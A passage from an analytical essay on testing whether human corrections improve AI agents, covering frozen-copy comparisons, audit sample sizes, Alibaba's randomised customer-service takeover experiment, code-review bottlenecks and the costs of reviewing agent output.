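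A follow-up on the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), tested whether their comments became vaguer or more repetitive. Four measures of wording, including how often comments pointed to particular code, showed no steady decline. Approvals did rise, but the cause remains unclear.

Interruptions are an even looser measure of errors. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from Anthropic, reports that only 32% of the times people interrupted Claude Code, they did so to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the improvement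 much more believable than fewer interventions alone would. However, Anthropic also released new models in those months, so the figures can't show that the agent learned from its users.

### What a sound test needs

The shop should keep a frozen copy of the agent to test whether corrections work. The copy runs on the same model as the live agent but without the rules or training that came from corrections. The shop can randomly assign a small share of customers to the frozen copy and have clerks judge drafts without knowing which version wrote them. Both versions then run in the same season, with similar customers and the same reviewers, so a lasting difference in their error rates must come from the corrections.

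Comparing this year's agent with last year's doesn't work if the company has upgraded the model in between. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, had a similar problem when studying a software company where developers' output kept rising as they used AI tools more. The researchers tried to separate the effect of accumulated use from that of three new AI models by including the models' release dates in their analysis. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when no model came out. It appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did, so they concluded that they could not separate the two effects.

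When the shop upgrades, it should put the new model into both versions. It could also briefly run the old and new models, each with and without the corrections, to see how much the upgrade helped and whether last year's rules still help the new model.

The agent's error rate can also fall because its cases get easier. Suppose it gets 10% of ordinary returns wrong and 40% of disputes. If disputes fall from half of the cases to a third, the overall error rate falls from 25% to 20% even though the agent hasn't changed. A frozen copy's error rate on the same cases would fall by the same amount, so the shop could tell that the mix of cases caused the drop. The shop can also compare error rates within each kind of case.

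The shop can compare the two versions with fewer cases if it tests both on the same held-out set. If the versions serve different customers, the shop needs about 1,100 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 25% to 20%. If both draft replies to the same cases, differences in difficulty cancel out, and about 280 cases give the same chance of detecting an update that fixes 7% of them and breaks 2%. The held-out cases should be more recent than the corrections, because otherwise one customer's messages about the same headphones might appear in both the training data and the test.

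The shop also needs blind audits of replies that nobody reviewed, since errors there leave no trace in the correction record. An auditor should judge each reply without knowing whether the agent or a clerk wrote it. If a share *p* of the replies is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* random audits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies this calculation to audits of whether staff at AI companies understand the research that AI does for them. With a failure rate of 5%, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 give a 99% chance. With a failure rate of 25%, nine and 17 audits are enough for the same chances. Under the proposal, auditors can choose many cases by importance or warning signs, but should pick some at random so that they can track trends.

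These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every error. If the shop's auditor misses one in five, the shop needs 57 audits instead of 45 for a 90% chance of finding an error. Finding one error is also weak evidence of how common errors are. If the auditor finds two in 45 audits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

The Stanford-led robot study found that corrections beat extra demonstrations, and the Carnegie Mellon study found that adapted agents wrote better first drafts. Both made comparisons of this kind, but neither tested its agents with real customers. Zhao and colleagues measured a rise in the adoption of suggestions during live work at Airbnb, but they did not run a frozen copy alongside.

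### The Alibaba experiment

The best evidence on how experts affect a live service comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment there with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024.

Alibaba had built an agent that could handle certain standard problems by following the same written procedures as its staff. Software labelled under 10% of incoming chats as AI-eligible. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise the agent on these chats and handle the rest themselves. The other 345 workers handled every chat without the agent. The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August, and the first two weeks of the month, before the agent was in use, provided a baseline.

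A supervised chat could reach the worker in three ways. One program checked for signs of frustration, and another checked for requests the agent couldn't handle. The worker could also take over without waiting for either program. After a takeover, the worker finished the chat.

Across all chats, introducing the agent cut the average duration by 3.2%, or about 15 seconds from a chat of nearly eight minutes. Customer ratings did not change significantly, nor did the share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week.

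AI-eligible chats became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, a clear loss that the overall result does not show. The share of customers who came back rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved.

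Wang and colleagues then matched each supervised chat with a similar one that a worker had handled without the agent.

| What happened in the supervised chat | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
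| Worker took over first | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, possibly by chance | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The paper describes the last group's chats as 64.6% shorter, but that number is a difference between logarithms, which corresponds to 48%.

When the problem was technical, workers resolved the chat after the agent failed, but this took extra time because the customer had to go through the agent's attempt before a person started on the problem. An escalation rule that identified technical requests at the start could avoid some of that delay.

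The chats that nobody took over account for nearly two-thirds of the fall in ratings. Customers in these chats were no more likely to come back than those served by a person, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well but pleased them less. Wang and colleagues suspect the reason is its style of communication. More takeovers might have raised the ratings, but would have used up much of the time the agent saved.

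Human takeovers worked worst with customers who were already frustrated. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, after several unhelpful exchanges, whereas technical escalations and workers' own takeovers came much earlier. Workers also made less effort after the late takeovers, sending an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in the other two groups. They took the initiative, for example by explaining or following up without being asked, in 44% of these chats, compared with about 57% of the others. They showed similar levels of empathy in all three groups.

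Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less when a chat looks beyond saving. That is plausible, but one message fewer in ten probably can't explain such a large fall in ratings. The comparison is also biased, because the researchers matched chats on features present at the start, such as the topic and the tone of the customer's first message, then singled out supervised chats in which the customer later became frustrated. The matched chats handled by human workers include both frustrated and satisfied customers. The figures therefore probably exaggerate the harm the agent did, and they can't prove that an earlier takeover would have prevented it. Alibaba could test this by randomly varying how readily the software escalates a chat.

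The chats that never involved the agent improved slightly. They became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Workers with the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one. Because these chats made up 94% of the total, they accounted for more than half of the total time saved. The improvement may partly reflect how Alibaba paid its workers. They earned a quality bonus on these chats but only a flat amount for each AI-eligible chat, which gave them a reason to focus on the chats with the bonus.

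This benefit makes it harder to decide who should supervise an agent. Wang and colleagues point out that specialist supervisors might notice frustration sooner, but they would constantly deal with unhappy customers and could lose touch with ordinary service work. Workers who both supervise agents and serve customers themselves keep their skills and improve the other chats, but may step in too late.

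The experiment tested whether workers could rescue a chat by taking it over. To test whether the agent learned from these takeovers, Alibaba would have had to compare an agent that received the workers' corrections with one that didn't. The experiment also had no group of customers served by the agent without supervision, so it can't show how many failures the workers prevented. Workers handled about three chats at once, so a chat's duration doesn't show how much labour it took. The agent dates from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A newer agent might leave fewer chats to rescue, although customers might still dislike its style.

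### When review becomes the bottleneck

The Taobao agent handled a small share of the work, so its supervisors could keep up. AI coding agents now produce so much code that reviewers often fall behind. Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that engineering directors began describing this shift around January 2026, after new models started writing more and better code.

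A small increase in work can cause a long delay once reviewers are nearly fully occupied. Suppose cases reach one clerk at random times and the reviews vary widely in length. If a review takes *s* minutes on average and reviews fill a share ρ of the clerk's time, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

s / (1 − ρ).

In a simple queueing model with one clerk, a three-minute review takes an average of six minutes, including the wait, if the clerk is busy half the time, 30 minutes at 90%, and an hour at 95%. If more work arrives than the clerk can handle, the backlog grows until the company slows the agent, adds reviewers or reviews less.

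He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, at a company that mostly chose to review less. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
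| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. This suggests reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for careful work, which the company's target did not increase.

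Changes the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision than the same developer's other changes that month, after adjustment for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came more from waiting than from extra rework. They may also have been more complex in ways the adjustment missed.

Less human review did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These rough measures can miss security flaws, later failures and code that is hard to maintain, but they suggest that some of the abandoned reviews had prevented few immediate problems.

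AI reviewers took over much of the checking, so human review limited the company's gains less than it might have. He and colleagues estimate that adopting and using AI raised output per developer by about 46% after allowing for company-wide trends. Some of their other methods gave smaller or statistically uncertain effects. The company had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so the results may be unusually favourable.

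Older figures point to the same strain. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, while review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. Pull requests increased much more than completed tasks, so their number may be a poor measure of useful work. The vendor compared different teams, so other differences between them could explain part of the results.

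The extra review tends to fall on the people whose judgment is scarcest. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool. Occasional contributors submitted more changes, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more and their own coding activity fell by 19%. Today's agents work very differently, but someone who knows the project still has to judge what they produce.

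In public projects, however, human oversight may be recovering. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. It also found that projects merged agents' changes several times faster than people's. A study by He and colleagues found the opposite within their company, perhaps partly because it compared changes by the same developer and adjusted for size.

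Agarwal and colleagues warn that whether agents' work gets more independent review than people's can depend on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The shop would face the same choice if a clerk asked the agent for a reply and then approved it.

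A review bottleneck also affects what the agent can learn, because approval without comment gives it no correction. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they spent on each. Running and testing the code ranked about one place higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, while writing feedback ranked 0.8 places lower. Running the code is a sensible way to find errors, but a reviewer who then just fixes them may never give the agent an explanation. A company that wants the agent to learn has to save the fix and set aside time to record the reason for it.

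### What review costs as the agent improves

Whether review is worth its cost depends on how good the agent has become. In this example, clerks review all 1,000 weekly cases in one part of the shop's work. With the earlier figures of $6 for a review, $200 for an error, a catch rate of 80% and a false correction rate of 2%, the weekly results are as follows.

| Agent's error rate | Errors fixed | Good replies spoiled | Net errors prevented | Loss avoided | Cost of review |
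|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 16 | 144 | $28,800 | $6,000 |
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 62 | $12,400 | $6,000 |
| 5% | 40 | 19 | 21 | $4,200 | $6,000 |
| 2% | 16 | 19.6 | −3.6 | −$720 | $6,000 |

At an error rate of 20%, full review saves far more than it costs. At 5%, which is below the 6.1% threshold for reviewing a case, it costs $1,800 a week more than it saves. At 2%, the clerks do more harm than good, even without counting their wages.

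The corrections also become less reliable as the agent improves. When the agent is wrong 20% of the time, 9% of the clerks' corrections are mistaken. When its error rate falls to 5%, almost a third of the corrections are mistaken, and at 2%, more than half are. A shop that trains on every correction could therefore improve the agent at first and damage it later, even if its clerks stay just as careful. As errors become rare, a second clerk should confirm each correction before the agent learns from it.

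The shop can save most of the money by reviewing selectively. Suppose that at the 5% error rate, a monitor can pick out 100 replies with a 30% error rate, leaving 900 with an error rate of about 2.2%. Reviewing only those 100 prevents 22.6 errors for $600. Reviewing all 1,000 prevents 21 errors for $6,000, because the clerks spoil slightly more of the other 900 than they fix. Reviewing a random 50 of the 900 as well costs another $300 and lets the shop check whether the monitor is missing a new kind of error.

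If corrections improve the agent, the shop should therefore move from full review to targeted checks and a random sample. If the error rate stays at 20%, the shop pays $6,000 a week for review and loses $11,200 to the errors that remain, a total of $17,200. If corrections bring the error rate down to 5% and the shop moves to selective review, the total falls to about $6,400.

Teaching the agent also costs money. A record as detailed as Airbnb's would add about $11.50 to the cost of each correction, or roughly $2,000 a week at the start. Over six months, this would total at most $53,000, which the later saving of $10,800 a week would repay in about five weeks. The shop would also have to pay people to write rules, train the model and test each update. If cases rarely repeat, corrections teach the agent little, and the shop may never recover these costs.

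The loop also shouldn't get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. If a new model alone reduces errors from 20% to 7% and the corrections reduce them further to 5%, the corrections prevent 20 errors a week, not 150. That saves $4,000 a week instead of $30,000, before subtracting the cost of review. Measuring the difference requires running a frozen copy of the agent, without the corrections, on the new model.

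Growing volume can also offset much of the improvement. If an agent's error rate fell from 20% to 5% while its cases grew 3.1 times, as pull requests did at He and colleagues' company, its weekly errors would fall only from 200 to 155.

The shop should use blind audits, not the number of corrections, to decide when to cut back on review. If the catch rate fell to 40% while the error rate stayed at 20%, corrections would drop from 17.6% to 9.6% of drafts. A manager who took that drop as evidence that the agent was learning and stopped the reviews would expose the shop to $40,000 of losses a week. Even after a justified reduction, the shop should keep the weekly random sample so that it notices if a policy change pushes errors among the unreviewed cases back up.
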